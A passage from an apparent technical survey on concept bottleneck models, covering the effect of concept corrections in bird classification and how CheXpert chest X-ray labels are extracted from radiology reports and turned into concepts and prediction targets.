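However, participants saw new names for the attributes. "Buff nape" became "warm-coloured eyebrow", and "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of raised feathers. A participant looking for a tuft was checking a different feature from the one in the detector's training labels. On 59 test photographs, the detectors' F1 ranged from 0.79 for buff breast and white throat to 0.38 for brown crown, while the model as a whole identified 81.4% of the birds. This fits the earlier finding that concepts can be harder to learn than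 classes, although the detectors had trained on neither species.

The 342 participants classified 73% of the birds correctly without help and 79% when they saw only the model's answer. They reached 82% when they also saw the concepts, and 83% when they could also correct them. Only the last two were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than seeing the answer alone. About a third of those who could correct concepts never did so. The others reached 86%, significantly above the 79% for seeing the answer alone, but they may simply have been more motivated.

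A parallel study on fraudulent emails used vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure", and correcting them did not improve accuracy. The researchers recommend concepts that are objective and easy to identify. The email task was also more familiar to participants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the concepts. Both studies used six concepts throughout, so they give no new estimate of how many concepts people can handle.

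### Fifty attributes, drawn 210 times

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, varied the attribute set itself. They wanted to know when correcting a concept makes the species prediction worse. If $R_S$ is the average loss on the test photographs after correcting the concepts in S, the harm is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_{\varnothing}.$$

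They measured it both partway through the corrections and after all of them, since a real user would usually correct only a few concepts. The experiment had five steps.

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from all 312 attributes, using the labels of individual images, and ranked the attributes by the size of their weights.
2. They drew 210 sets of 50 attributes, 30 at each of seven settings of a bias b between −6 and 6. Each attribute had a sampling weight proportional to $e^{-br}$, where r runs from 0 for the most important attribute to 1 for the least. At b = 6 the most important attribute had about 400 times the weight of the least important, at b = 0 all had equal weight, and at b = −6 the preference was reversed.
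3. For each set, they trained a new linear classifier on the 50 true labels and computed the set's incompleteness,

$$\Omega = \frac{\hat{H}(Y \mid C)}{\hat{H}(Y)}.$$

   The numerator is this classifier's best validation loss. The denominator is the loss of a classifier that uses only the frequency of each species.

4. They sorted the sets by Ω into ten bands and took eight from each, which gave 80 sets with values from 0.597 to 0.863.
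5. They trained three models on each set, 240 in all.

For 200 equally common species, the denominator is ln 200, or 5.30. An Ω of 0.597 then corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely species, and 0.863 to that of choosing among 97. Ω depends on what a linear classifier can extract from noisy labels, so it does not strictly measure the missing information.

Each model had 50 concept scores and 32 additional values, called the residual, which could carry information missing from the concepts. Corrections left the residual unchanged. The first model was trained in the ordinary way. The second was also trained to predict well after all 50 concepts were corrected, and the third had a further penalty whenever one more correction increased the loss. Verghese and colleagues then corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for every model.

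With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. In the second model, the same corrections reduced the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of correction orders still passed through a harmful state. The extra penalty reduced that share to 51.4% and the average largest harm along the way from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed close to 78% for all three models.

These harms are small. A rise of 0.0198 in the loss means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the right species falls by about 2%. An order counts as harmful if it has an increase above one hundred-millionth, so 91.2% sounds worse than it is.

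Harm was greater for less complete sets. A one-standard-deviation increase in Ω was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in the harm after all corrections, 0.08 in the largest harm during the corrections and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders. Sets with high Ω contain more attributes with small weights, which may also be rarer or noisier, so missing information may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment on artificial data, Verghese and colleagues directly controlled the importance of the missing concepts. Greater importance was associated with more harm after all corrections and a larger share of harmful orders, but not with a larger maximum harm during the corrections.

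An example adapted from their proof shows how correcting a concept to its true value can make the model's prediction worse. Suppose the target is C + 3U, where C is a labelled concept and U a missing one, both 0 or 1. The residual Z is 1 if U differs from the predicted value of C and 0 if not, so the model recovers U by comparing Z with that predicted value.

1. Let C = 1 and U = 1, so the target is 4. The model wrongly predicts 0 for C, and since U differs from this prediction, Z = 1.
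2. From the predicted 0 and Z = 1, the model recovers U = 1. It answers 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1.
3. A person corrects C to 1, but Z stays at 1. The model now concludes that U differs from 1 and must be 0.
4. It answers 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 3.

The proof extends this case to show that the harm can be arbitrarily large, even when two proposed conditions for harmless leakage hold exactly or almost exactly. One possible remedy is to let the residual change as well, as Marcou and colleagues do by modeling the concepts and the residual as jointly Gaussian. Correcting a concept then also shifts the residual values correlated with it.

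### When one set decides the winner

Papers often conclude that one method beats another after trying both on a single reduced set. Results from the 80 sets can be used to estimate the risk of doing this. The third model was less accurate than the second by an average of 0.10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16). With 80 sets, that interval implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.27 points across sets. If the differences are normally distributed, a researcher who tried only one set would have had about a 36% chance of finding the third model more accurate.

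The result for harmful orders is much more reliable. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders by an average of 39.9 points, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 11 points between sets, so almost any single set would have shown the reduction. One set can be enough to detect a large effect, but not the differences of a fraction of a point that often separate methods in a results table. The spread is probably wider for methods with different architectures, since these models shared their architecture and starting parameters.

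Which method performs best can also depend on how much information is missing. A residual is meant to help when the concepts do not determine the species, so a win on CUB-Incomplete is weak evidence about results with all 112 concepts. CUB-Incomplete is also only one of the 1,184,040 ways to choose seven groups out of 28. Repeating the training with new random seeds measures the variation between training runs on its 22 concepts, but not the variation between sets of concepts. Similarly, the comparison of mRMR with a random order used only one fixed order, so it does not measure the variation between random orders. The gap at eight concepts is too large to attribute confidently to an unlucky order, but its exact size depends on the order used.

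A fairer test would draw several sets, train both methods on each and compare their results set by set. With a standard deviation of 0.27 points, it would take nearly 60 sets to detect a difference of 0.10 points four times out of five, but only a few to detect a difference of 0.5 points.

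## How X-ray labels are extracted from radiology reports

CheXpert's labels come from software that reads only the radiologist's report, whereas CUB's come from workers who looked at the photographs. The software can misread the report, and even a correctly read report can differ from what the X-ray shows. Newer software makes fewer mistakes than the 2019 original, but it cannot recover a finding that the radiologist did not write down.

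### The 14 observations

Before choosing the observations, Irvin and colleagues had a radiologist review 1,000 reports to see what software could feasibly extract. They followed the Fleischner Society's glossary of chest imaging terms where it applied. Unlike the other observations, pneumonia is a diagnosis, which normally also depends on symptoms and tests, but the team included it to cover images that suggest an infection.

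Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, counted the software's labels for 190,460 CheXpert reports, after removing duplicates:

| Observation | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 16,795 | – | – | 173,665 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum (wide central chest) | 9,129 | 15,165 | 10,278 | 155,888 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 23,302 | 7,809 | 6,682 | 152,667 |
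| Lung Opacity (abnormally white area) | 94,156 | 5,006 | 4,404 | 86,894 |
| Lung Lesion (such as a nodule) | 6,955 | 758 | 1,084 | 181,663 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 49,725 | 15,867 | 11,746 | 113,122 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 12,977 | 19,397 | 24,345 | 133,741 |
| Pneumonia | 4,647 | 1,851 | 15,907 | 168,055 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 29,818 | 1,018 | 29,832 | 129,792 |
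| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 17,688 | 47,566 | 2,704 | 122,502 |
| Pleural Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 77,028 | 25,097 | 9,565 | 78,770 |
| Pleural Other | 2,481 | 210 | 1,801 | 185,968 |
| Fracture | 7,364 | 1,960 | 488 | 180,648 |
| Support Devices | 107,601 | 5,319 | 910 | 76,630 |

Excluding "No Finding", 71% of CheXpert labels are blank and 6% are explicit denials. If a benchmark counts blanks as "absent", about 12 of every 13 "absent" labels come from reports that didn't mention the finding. Irvin and colleagues' table doesn't show this split because its "negative" column includes the blanks.

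The counts also reflect reporting habits. Radiologists report that a pneumothorax is absent 2.7 times as often as they report that one is present, presumably because it is dangerous to miss. They almost never report that atelectasis is absent. Pneumonia is labeled uncertain more than three times as often as it is labeled positive.

Some observations are special cases of others. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, describe these parents and children:

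- Lung Opacity
  - Edema
  - Consolidation
  - Atelectasis
- Enlarged Cardiomediastinum
  - Cardiomegaly

The labels often contradict this hierarchy. Cardiomegaly is positive in 23,302 reports, but its parent, Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, is positive in only 9,129. At least 60% of the reports with a positive label for Cardiomegaly therefore have no positive label for its parent. A model trained with blanks treated as "absent" would learn that an enlarged heart usually occurs without an enlarged cardiomediastinum.

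### One report, step by step

The labeler works on the "Impression", the report's summary section. Take this invented example:

1. Left chest tube in place. Cannot exclude pneumothorax.
2. Small left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion.
3. Opacity at the left lung base. Findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation.
4. Heart size is stable. No evidence of pulmonary edema.

The software first searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled by hand. It then analyses the grammar of each sentence and classifies each mention it found by applying uncertainty rules, then negation rules, then further uncertainty rules. The first rule that matches a mention determines its class, and a mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

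| Mention | Observation | Deciding words | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest tube | Support Devices | none | positive |
| pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | "cannot exclude" | uncertain |
| left pleural effusion | Pleural Effusion | none | positive |
| right pleural effusion | Pleural Effusion | "no" | negative |
| opacity | Lung Opacity | none | positive |
| atelectasis | Atelectasis | "may represent" | uncertain |
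| consolidation | Consolidation | "may represent" | uncertain |
| heart size | Cardiomegaly | "stable" | uncertain |
| pulmonary edema | Edema | "no evidence of" | negative |

The rule for "cannot exclude" has to run before the negation rule that looks for "exclude" before a finding. Otherwise, the negation rule would mark the pneumothorax as denied. "Heart size is stable" is uncertain because a stable heart can be either normal or enlarged, even though the radiologist may have been quite sure.

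Finally, the software combines the mentions of each observation into one label. An observation is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are denials. An observation with no mentions stays blank. The effusion in the example is therefore positive, despite the denial on the right. The example has three positive labels, four uncertain, one negative and six blank.

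"No Finding" is positive when none of the 12 pathologies is positive or uncertain, and blank otherwise. Support devices don't count, so a report that mentions only a chest tube gets a positive "No Finding". A report containing only "heart size is stable" leaves it blank, because cardiomegaly is then labeled uncertain. Abnormalities outside the list don't count either. The sample report in Irvin and colleagues' paper mentions mild degenerative changes in the spine, and if that had been its only remark, "No Finding" would have been positive. Jain and colleagues describe the label as requiring that the report mention no abnormality at all, which is stricter than the actual rule.

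### Accuracy at reading reports

To test the labeler, two radiologists independently labelled 1,000 reports with the same four values and settled their disagreements by discussion. The reports came from 1,000 patients whose studies had not been used to develop the labeler. Irvin and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for detecting mentions of an observation, negation and uncertainty.

| Observation | Mention | Denial | Uncertainty |
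|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.924 |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 | 0.833 | 0.936 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.762 |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.707 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.973 | 0.909 | 0.727 |
| Pneumonia | 0.992 | 0.750 | 0.817 |
| Lung Opacity | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.286 |
| Support Devices | 0.933 | 0.720 | – |
| Pleural Other | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.769 |
| No Finding | 0.769 | – | – |
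| Average over all observations | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.770 |

The CheXpert labeler found mentions reliably but was much weaker on uncertainty, especially for lung opacity. Some of these scores are based on very few reports. The labeler marks "Pleural Other" as denied in only 0.11% of reports, so the perfect score for that task means little. On denied cardiomegaly, the CheXpert labeler scored 0.909, while the software used for an earlier X-ray collection scored zero.

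None of the three tasks measures whether a positive label is correct, which matters most for a concept benchmark. If the software marks a fracture as present when the radiologist wrote that there was none, its mention score doesn't drop.

Smit and colleagues used a broader score, which averages F1 over positive, negative and uncertain labels, weighting each by how often it occurs. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the CheXpert labeler scored 0.743. A radiologist scored 0.805 when judged against a second radiologist's labels, so even experts often disagree about what a report says.

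Many of the labeler's mistakes come from phrases that its rules don't cover. It marked a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". It missed "heart is mildly enlarged" because its list contained "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. It also marked support devices as present in "interval removal of PICC lines" (PICC lines are a type of catheter).

### CheXbert

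CheXbert replaces the rules with a version of BERT, a neural network for text, that was pretrained on biomedical writing. Smit and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output, which gave them plenty of examples without labelling by hand. They then trained it further on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, along with a copy of each report machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording.

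CheXbert scored 0.798 on the MIMIC-CXR reports, almost as high as the radiologist. A standard BERT scored 0.705 when trained only on the radiologists' labels, 0.755 when trained only on the labeler's output, and 0.775 when trained on both. Adding the back-translated copies raised this to 0.795, so CheXbert's biomedical pretraining added only the last 0.003.

The gains over the rules were largest for pneumonia (0.151), fracture (0.120) and consolidation (0.105). Five of the 14 observations, including edema and pleural effusion, showed no significant difference. On one processor core, CheXbert labelled all 190,460 reports in 3.7 hours, while the rules took 36 hours.

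### Labels made from the images

For CheXpert's validation and test sets, radiologists labelled the X-rays directly, without the patient's history or earlier scans. They rated each observation as present, likely, unlikely or absent, and Irvin and colleagues counted "likely" as present before taking the majority vote. Five radiologists' votes set the test labels, and three others labelled the same studies to provide a human score for comparison with models.

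The 500 test studies came from the 1,000 whose reports radiologists had already labelled. Each study therefore has two sets of labels made by people, one from the report and one from the image, so software errors can't affect a comparison between them. To get reliable scores, Jain and colleagues kept only the eight observations present in at least 50 of the 500 images. The six they left out include fracture and pneumonia.

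They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For cardiomegaly, the image and report labels agree in 384 of the 500 studies, or 76.8%. But 69.8% of the image labels and 87% of the report labels are negative, so they would agree by chance in 0.302 × 0.13 + 0.698 × 0.87 = 64.7% of studies, which gives a kappa of only 0.34.

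| Observation | Present on image | Present on image, not in report | In report, not on image | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Pleural Effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Lung Opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
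| No Finding | 62 | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |

Kappa is given as a range because Jain and colleagues calculated it twice, counting every uncertain report label first as wrong and then as right. The counts in the table match the second calculation. For atelectasis, agreement is no better than chance in the first calculation and moderate in the second.

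### Why a correctly read report can give a wrong label

Readers who saw only the Impression section of each report missed two-thirds of the enlarged hearts. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements between the report and image labels explained that patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and their reports often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In other cases, the report mentions the enlarged heart in its detailed Findings section but not in the Impression.

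Pleural effusion and edema show the opposite pattern, with more findings that appear only in the report than only on the image. The reporting radiologist could compare the image with earlier scans. "Decreased pulmonary edema" means some edema remains, but it may be too faint to identify without those scans. Some effusions were borderline, and radiologists use different thresholds for calling an effusion present. Reports also contain mistakes, such as an effusion that the radiologist overlooked.

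Jain and colleagues attribute the poor result for enlarged cardiomediastinum to the labelling instructions. People reading the reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so when they marked cardiomegaly, they left its parent label, enlarged cardiomediastinum, blank. But at most 65 reports were positive for cardiomegaly, so the instructions can explain no more than 65 of the 223 missing labels. Most of the other reports probably didn't mention enlarged cardiomediastinum.

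These errors limit how much reading the reports more accurately can improve the labels. When checked against the images, the labels the radiologists assigned from reports had an average F1 between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels were treated. The CheXpert labeler scored 0.54, so replacing it with a human reader would not clearly improve the results.

A network trained on report labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. Irvin and colleagues scored their image classifier and the labeler's output against the image labels on five findings. The classifier did at least as well as the report labels on every finding except atelectasis, even when all uncertain report labels were counted as correct. Random errors in the report labels probably cancel out to some extent over so many training examples. A benchmark that scores such a network against report labels will count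 some of its correct answers as errors.

### VisualCheXbert

VisualCheXbert tries to predict from a report what a radiologist would see in the image. Jain and colleagues built it in four steps.

1. They trained an image classifier on CheXpert's X-rays and report labels.
2. They ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images to get a probability for each of the 14 observations.
3. They trained a BERT model to predict those probabilities from the Impression alone.
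4. For each of the eight common observations, they fitted a logistic regression that converts all 14 BERT outputs into a yes-or-no label.

The resulting labels had an average F1 of 0.68 against the image labels, up from 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler. A logistic regression applied directly to the CheXpert labeler's output achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.65 without a new reading of the text. Jain and colleagues trained both regressions on the test set's image labels, leaving out one study at a time. When they replaced the regression in step 4 with simple thresholds from the validation set, the score fell to 0.61.

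Nearly half of the average gain comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73. But just over half of the test images show this finding, so marking it as present in every study would already give an F1 of 0.67. For edema, pleural effusion and support devices, VisualCheXbert was not significantly better than the CheXpert labeler.

VisualCheXbert's outputs have another drawback as concept labels, because each one depends on the report's other findings, which also give clues about the kind of patient. In a separate analysis of the radiologists' report labels, Jain and colleagues found that a reported fracture multiplied the odds of a support device on the image by 0.17. They attribute this to patients with fractures often coming through the emergency department, while many patients with devices are in intensive care. Such associations help to guess a missing label, but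 they make the labels less suitable for testing whether a model recognises each concept from its own visual evidence. VisualCheXbert also learned from an image classifier, so a high score against its labels may partly reflect agreement between two networks.

### Report labelling with large language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used large language models to extract labels from the reports. *ChexFract* (2025) found that the CheXpert labeler missed many fractures that radiologists had clearly described, and relabeled the MIMIC-CXR test reports with GPT-4o. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a language model's labels to train a smaller BERT labeler that covers 76 kinds of abnormality. Future concept sets can therefore include more than CheXpert's 14 observations.

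The best measurement of the improvement comes from chest CT scans. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 reports for 18 abnormalities. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 72, so it is useful for finding errors, but its corrections should be checked.

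Hospitals often can't send reports to an outside company, so some label extraction uses small models that run locally. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) trains models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to output each finding and the words in the report that support it. Someone who doubts a concept label can then check it against those words.

Some work on concept bottlenecks still uses hand-written rules. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, rejected MIMIC-CXR's CheXpert labels as noisy, but extracted their own 11 concepts with phrase lists and negation rules. Unlike the CheXpert labeler, their method uses the Findings section as well as the Impression.

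How much these better labelers can help depends on where the remaining errors come from, and recent audits reach different conclusions about that. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked the labels of 120 CheXpert images, and at least one of them disagreed with the label in 70 cases. The radiology report supported the expert in 64 of the 70, which the paper takes as a sign of extraction errors. But its reviewers read both the Findings and the Impression sections, so in some of the 64 cases the labeler may have labeled the Impression correctly and missed a finding that appeared only in the Findings.

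Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, found almost the reverse for cardiomegaly in MIMIC-CXR. Of 1,080 X-rays on which radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart, only 14 had a positive report label, 55 had a label explicitly denying the finding, and 1,011 had no mention of it. A language model can't extract a finding that isn't in the report. The 1% detection rate should not be applied to other data, because the sample excluded patients who went to intensive care and 92% of its studies carried a "No Finding" label, compared with 9% of the CheXpert reports.

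Another approach is to compare the text with the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether a report agrees with an image classifier's scores. In a controlled test, the model was right for 98.5% of pairs, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules given the same information. The model has not yet been tested on X-rays paired with their own reports, and radiologists have not yet been asked whether its warnings are correct.

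The choice between report and image labels can also change which model performs best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists label 650 studies from Cambridge twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. The classifiers' AUROC scores and ranking differed between the two sets of labels, and for some findings the best model under one set failed under the other. A concept model that ranks first on CheXpert's report labels may therefore rank lower on the radiologists' image labels.

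## Turning X-ray labels into concepts and a prediction target

A bottleneck model needs a target as well as concepts, but CheXpert provides only 14 observations. Researchers usually use "No Finding" as the target and the other 13 observations as concepts. The CheXpert labeler derives "No Finding" from 12 of those 13 labels, so the target is close to a logical function of the concepts. Whether a model could in principle predict every target correctly then depends on a small decision about uncertain labels.

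### Converting the labels to numbers

Each CheXpert label has four possible values, which must be converted to numbers for a bottleneck model. Positive becomes 1 and negative becomes 0, but researchers disagree about the rest. Chauhan and colleagues set uncertain labels to 0. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) sets them to 0.5 to study how models handle a doctor's uncertainty. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), which studies how several hospitals can train one model without exchanging patient data, sets them to 1. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) removes every sample that has an uncertain label.

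| Source | Uncertain | Blank | Views | Selection and split (training–validation–test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | 0 | not stated | not stated | official training set, 80–10–10 |
| Collins and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | not stated | official training set, 80–10–10, using a quarter of the training part |
| Fenoglio and colleagues | 1 | 0 | frontal only | last study of each patient, equal classes, 70–10–20 |
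| Laguna and colleagues | sample deleted | not stated | not stated | last image of each patient, 80–10–10 |

The three parts of Chauhan and colleagues' split add up to 223,414 of the dataset's 224,316 images, so the side views must be included. Their sizes are within one image of 80%, 10% and 10% of that total, which suggests a split by image and not by patient. CheXpert has more than three images per patient on average, and a frontal and a side view from the same study share one report and its labels. A split by image can therefore put images of the same patient, and even of the same study with the same labels, in both the training and test sets. Keeping one study or image per patient prevents this.

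Fenoglio and colleagues merge the official training and validation files before splitting the data, so a few of the radiologists' image labels are mixed in with the software-generated labels.

Collins and colleagues report that only 5% of labels are uncertain, but a few findings account for most of them. By Smit and colleagues' counts, setting uncertain labels to 1 instead of 0 raises the prevalence of atelectasis from 15.7% to 31.3% and that of pneumonia from 2.4% to 10.8%. Pleural effusion rises only from 40% to 45%. With uncertain labels set to 1, the radiologist only raised the possibility of pneumonia for about three-quarters of the X-rays labelled "pneumonia". The "pneumonia" scores in two papers may therefore refer to rather different concepts.

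### The target as a function of the concepts

Let $r_j$ be the label of pathology j, where j runs over the 12 pathologies and leaves out Support Devices. Write y = 1 for an abnormal X-ray, meaning one without a positive "No Finding" label. The labeler's rule is then

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_j \text{ is positive or uncertain for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

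Now convert the labels. Let $c_j$ be 1 for positive, 0 for negative or blank, and u for uncertain. If u is greater than 0, an X-ray is abnormal exactly when some pathology has a value above 0:

$$y = 1 \iff \max_j c_j > 0.$$

The concepts then determine the target completely. If u = 0, a concept with the value 1 still guarantees an abnormal target, but twelve zeros no longer guarantee a normal one. The labels for four invented reports show the difference. (The table assumes that blanks become 0 under every rule.)

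| Report | Uncertain = 0 | Uncertain = 0.5 | Uncertain = 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | normal |
| Normal, with a pacemaker | Support Devices 1 | Support Devices 1 | Support Devices 1 | normal |
| "Possible pneumonia" and nothing else | all 0 | Pneumonia 0.5 | Pneumonia 1 | abnormal |
| Definite pleural effusion | Pleural Effusion 1 | Pleural Effusion 1 | Pleural Effusion 1 | abnormal |

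With uncertain labels set to 0, the normal report and the "possible pneumonia" report have the same 13 concept labels but different targets. Any function f of those labels gives both reports the same answer, so it must be wrong on one of them. A linear layer had been enough for this step on the birds, and Chauhan and colleagues used a network with 128 hidden units on CheXpert, but even a more flexible f like this cannot avoid the error.

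A trained model can partly get around the limit when it runs on its own predicted scores. If the lungs look slightly cloudy, the pneumonia score might be 0.3 instead of 0.02, and f can use that as a sign of an abnormal X-ray. If someone then corrects the score to the recorded label of 0, that information is lost, and a right answer may become wrong.

The pacemaker report contains Support Devices, the one concept that the rule doesn't use. When the other 12 concepts determine the target, Support Devices gives f no additional information. It may do so when uncertain labels are set to 0. If patients with tubes and pacemakers are sicker on average, their reports probably contain more hedged findings, so a device suggests that some of the twelve zeros were uncertain labels. f would then rate the healthy pacemaker patient as more abnormal than the labeler's rule does.

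Laguna and colleagues' rule removes the conflict by deleting the X-ray with the "possible pneumonia" report. But a pathology reported as uncertain always makes the target abnormal, so nearly all the deleted X-rays are abnormal. The exceptions are normal X-rays on which only the support device was in doubt. The deleted X-rays are also those the radiologist was unsure about, so the remaining 49,408 images are probably an easier test.

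### Non-zero values for uncertain labels

Collins and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment on CheXpert. In both, they corrected randomly chosen concepts and measured the AUROC for the target.

The first added artificial doubt by replacing each label with a random number, between 1 − δ and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and δ if it was absent. At δ = 0 the labels are unchanged, and at δ = 1 they are pure noise. Models trained on ordinary labels gained much less from these softened corrections, even when δ was low. Training on softened labels restored some of the benefit, but too much softening did harm.

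The drop could also happen without any loss of information. Suppose f adds up the 12 pathology scores, and δ = 0.5. Rounding each softened label at 0.5 still recovers the original. But the softened labels for a normal X-ray add up to 3.0 on average, and those for an X-ray with one finding add up to 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each total. The abnormal X-ray therefore gets the higher total only about 76% of the time, rather than always, as it did with the original labels. An f trained on softened labels could learn to round them before adding, which would fit the improvement that Collins and colleagues found.

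For the second kind of experiment, they returned to CheXpert's own uncertain labels and varied the number used to represent them, separately in training and testing. Because the official test set has no uncertain labels, they made a new one from the training data. The value used in training made little difference, which they attribute partly to the small number of uncertain labels. The value used at test time mattered much more, and non-zero values improved the results of interventions. They reason that a model given a zero cannot distinguish an uncertain finding from a negative one.

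That is correct, but the labeler's rule suggests a less favorable explanation. The rule always gives an X-ray with an uncertain pathology an abnormal target, so inserting 0.5 for "possible pneumonia" gives f a value that never occurs for a pathology on a normal X-ray in this dataset. The intervention would help even if the model could not represent a doctor's doubt, as long as f treated higher pathology scores as signs of abnormality. Scoring the same interventions against a target from another source, such as a radiologist's overall judgement of the image, could separate the two explanations. If non-zero values still helped, the case that models make good use of doubt would be much stronger.

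Collins and colleagues point out that the uncertain label may reflect the radiologist's uncertainty or difficulty extracting the label from the text.

### Interventions on a target built from the same labels

An intervention on CheXpert supplies the values from which the software computed the target label, whereas an intervention on CUB supplies facts about a bird whose species label comes from a separate source. When an intervention sets all 13 CheXpert labels and uncertain labels count as 1, a perfect score shows only that f has learned to check whether any of 12 labels is above zero.

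The earlier part of an intervention curve is not much more informative. Smit and colleagues' counts give an average of about two positive pathologies per abnormal report. Imagine a model whose image network has learned nothing and produces the same 13 scores for every X-ray, while its f follows the labeler's rule. Its AUROC is 0.5. Now correct five of the 13 concepts at random. For an abnormal X-ray with two positive findings, the chance that the five include at least one of them is

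$$1 - \binom{11}{5} \Big/ \binom{13}{5} = 1 - \frac{462}{1287} \approx 0.64.$$

Those X-rays now score higher than every normal one. The remaining 36% are tied with the normal ones, so the AUROC rises to 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. After five answers, a model with no access to the images would therefore exceed the 0.765 that Laguna and colleagues' ordinary bottleneck model reached on MIMIC-CXR before any corrections. MIMIC-CXR's labels come from the same software.

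The same arithmetic affects research on which concept to ask a doctor about. Chauhan and colleagues built a policy that picks the next question by weighing the model's uncertainty about a concept, how much the answer would change the prediction, and how hard the finding is to label. They scored this difficulty as 1, 3 or 10 after consulting medical experts. Their policy beat both a random order and the best fixed order on CheXpert. But a single "present" for any pathology settles this target, so a good policy largely needs to find a positive quickly. On a normal X-ray, the doctor has to answer "absent" 12 times, and by then has read the whole X-ray and no longer needs the model's prediction of whether it is normal.

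Laguna and colleagues turned the benefit of interventions into a measure, which they call intervenability. With $\hat{c}$ for the predicted concepts and $c'$ for the concepts after correction, it is the average fall in the target loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\hat{c}), y) - L_Y(f(c'), y)\big].$$

When the concepts determine the target, a suitable f can bring the second loss close to zero after a full correction. The score is then close to the loss before correction, so a model with a worse image network can score higher. Laguna and colleagues make the related point that supplying the true concept values should change little if a network already represents the concepts almost perfectly.

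Their main interest is in networks without a bottleneck. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the concepts from one layer's activations. To intervene, they look for activations $z'$ that stay close to the original z but make the probe q output the corrected concepts:

$$\arg\min_{z'} \; \lambda L_C(q(z'), c') + d(z, z').$$

Here d is a distance, usually Euclidean, and λ sets how much weight the corrections get. The rest of the network runs on $z'$. On both chest X-ray datasets, these interventions did not help an ordinary network until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned it to respond to them. The fine-tuned network then did better than the bottleneck model. Bottleneck models built on top of an already trained network gained nothing from corrections or got worse.

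Laguna and colleagues liken this last result to their results on artificial data with an incomplete concept set, where 90 of the 120 concepts behind the target were hidden. Missing concepts are an unlikely cause on the X-rays, though, because once the uncertain samples are removed, the 12 pathologies determine the target exactly, provided that blanks count as 0. A more likely cause is that the edits to the activations targeted concepts that were poorly located in the network. On MIMIC-CXR, a probe on the ordinary network had an average AUROC of 0.743 for the concepts.

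The set-up is defensible because the hard part of the task is getting from the pixels to the 13 findings, and the labeler's rule doesn't help with that. A known rule also makes errors easier to trace, because if f is sound, they must come from the image network. In Fenoglio and colleagues' experiments with all the data in one place, an ordinary network classified 72.0% of X-rays correctly, a concept bottleneck model 70.7% and a concept embedding model 66.6%. The two classes were equally large, so guessing would give 50%. With perfect concept predictions, the bottleneck model would have reached almost 100%, so nearly all of its 29-point shortfall comes from errors in predicting the concepts.

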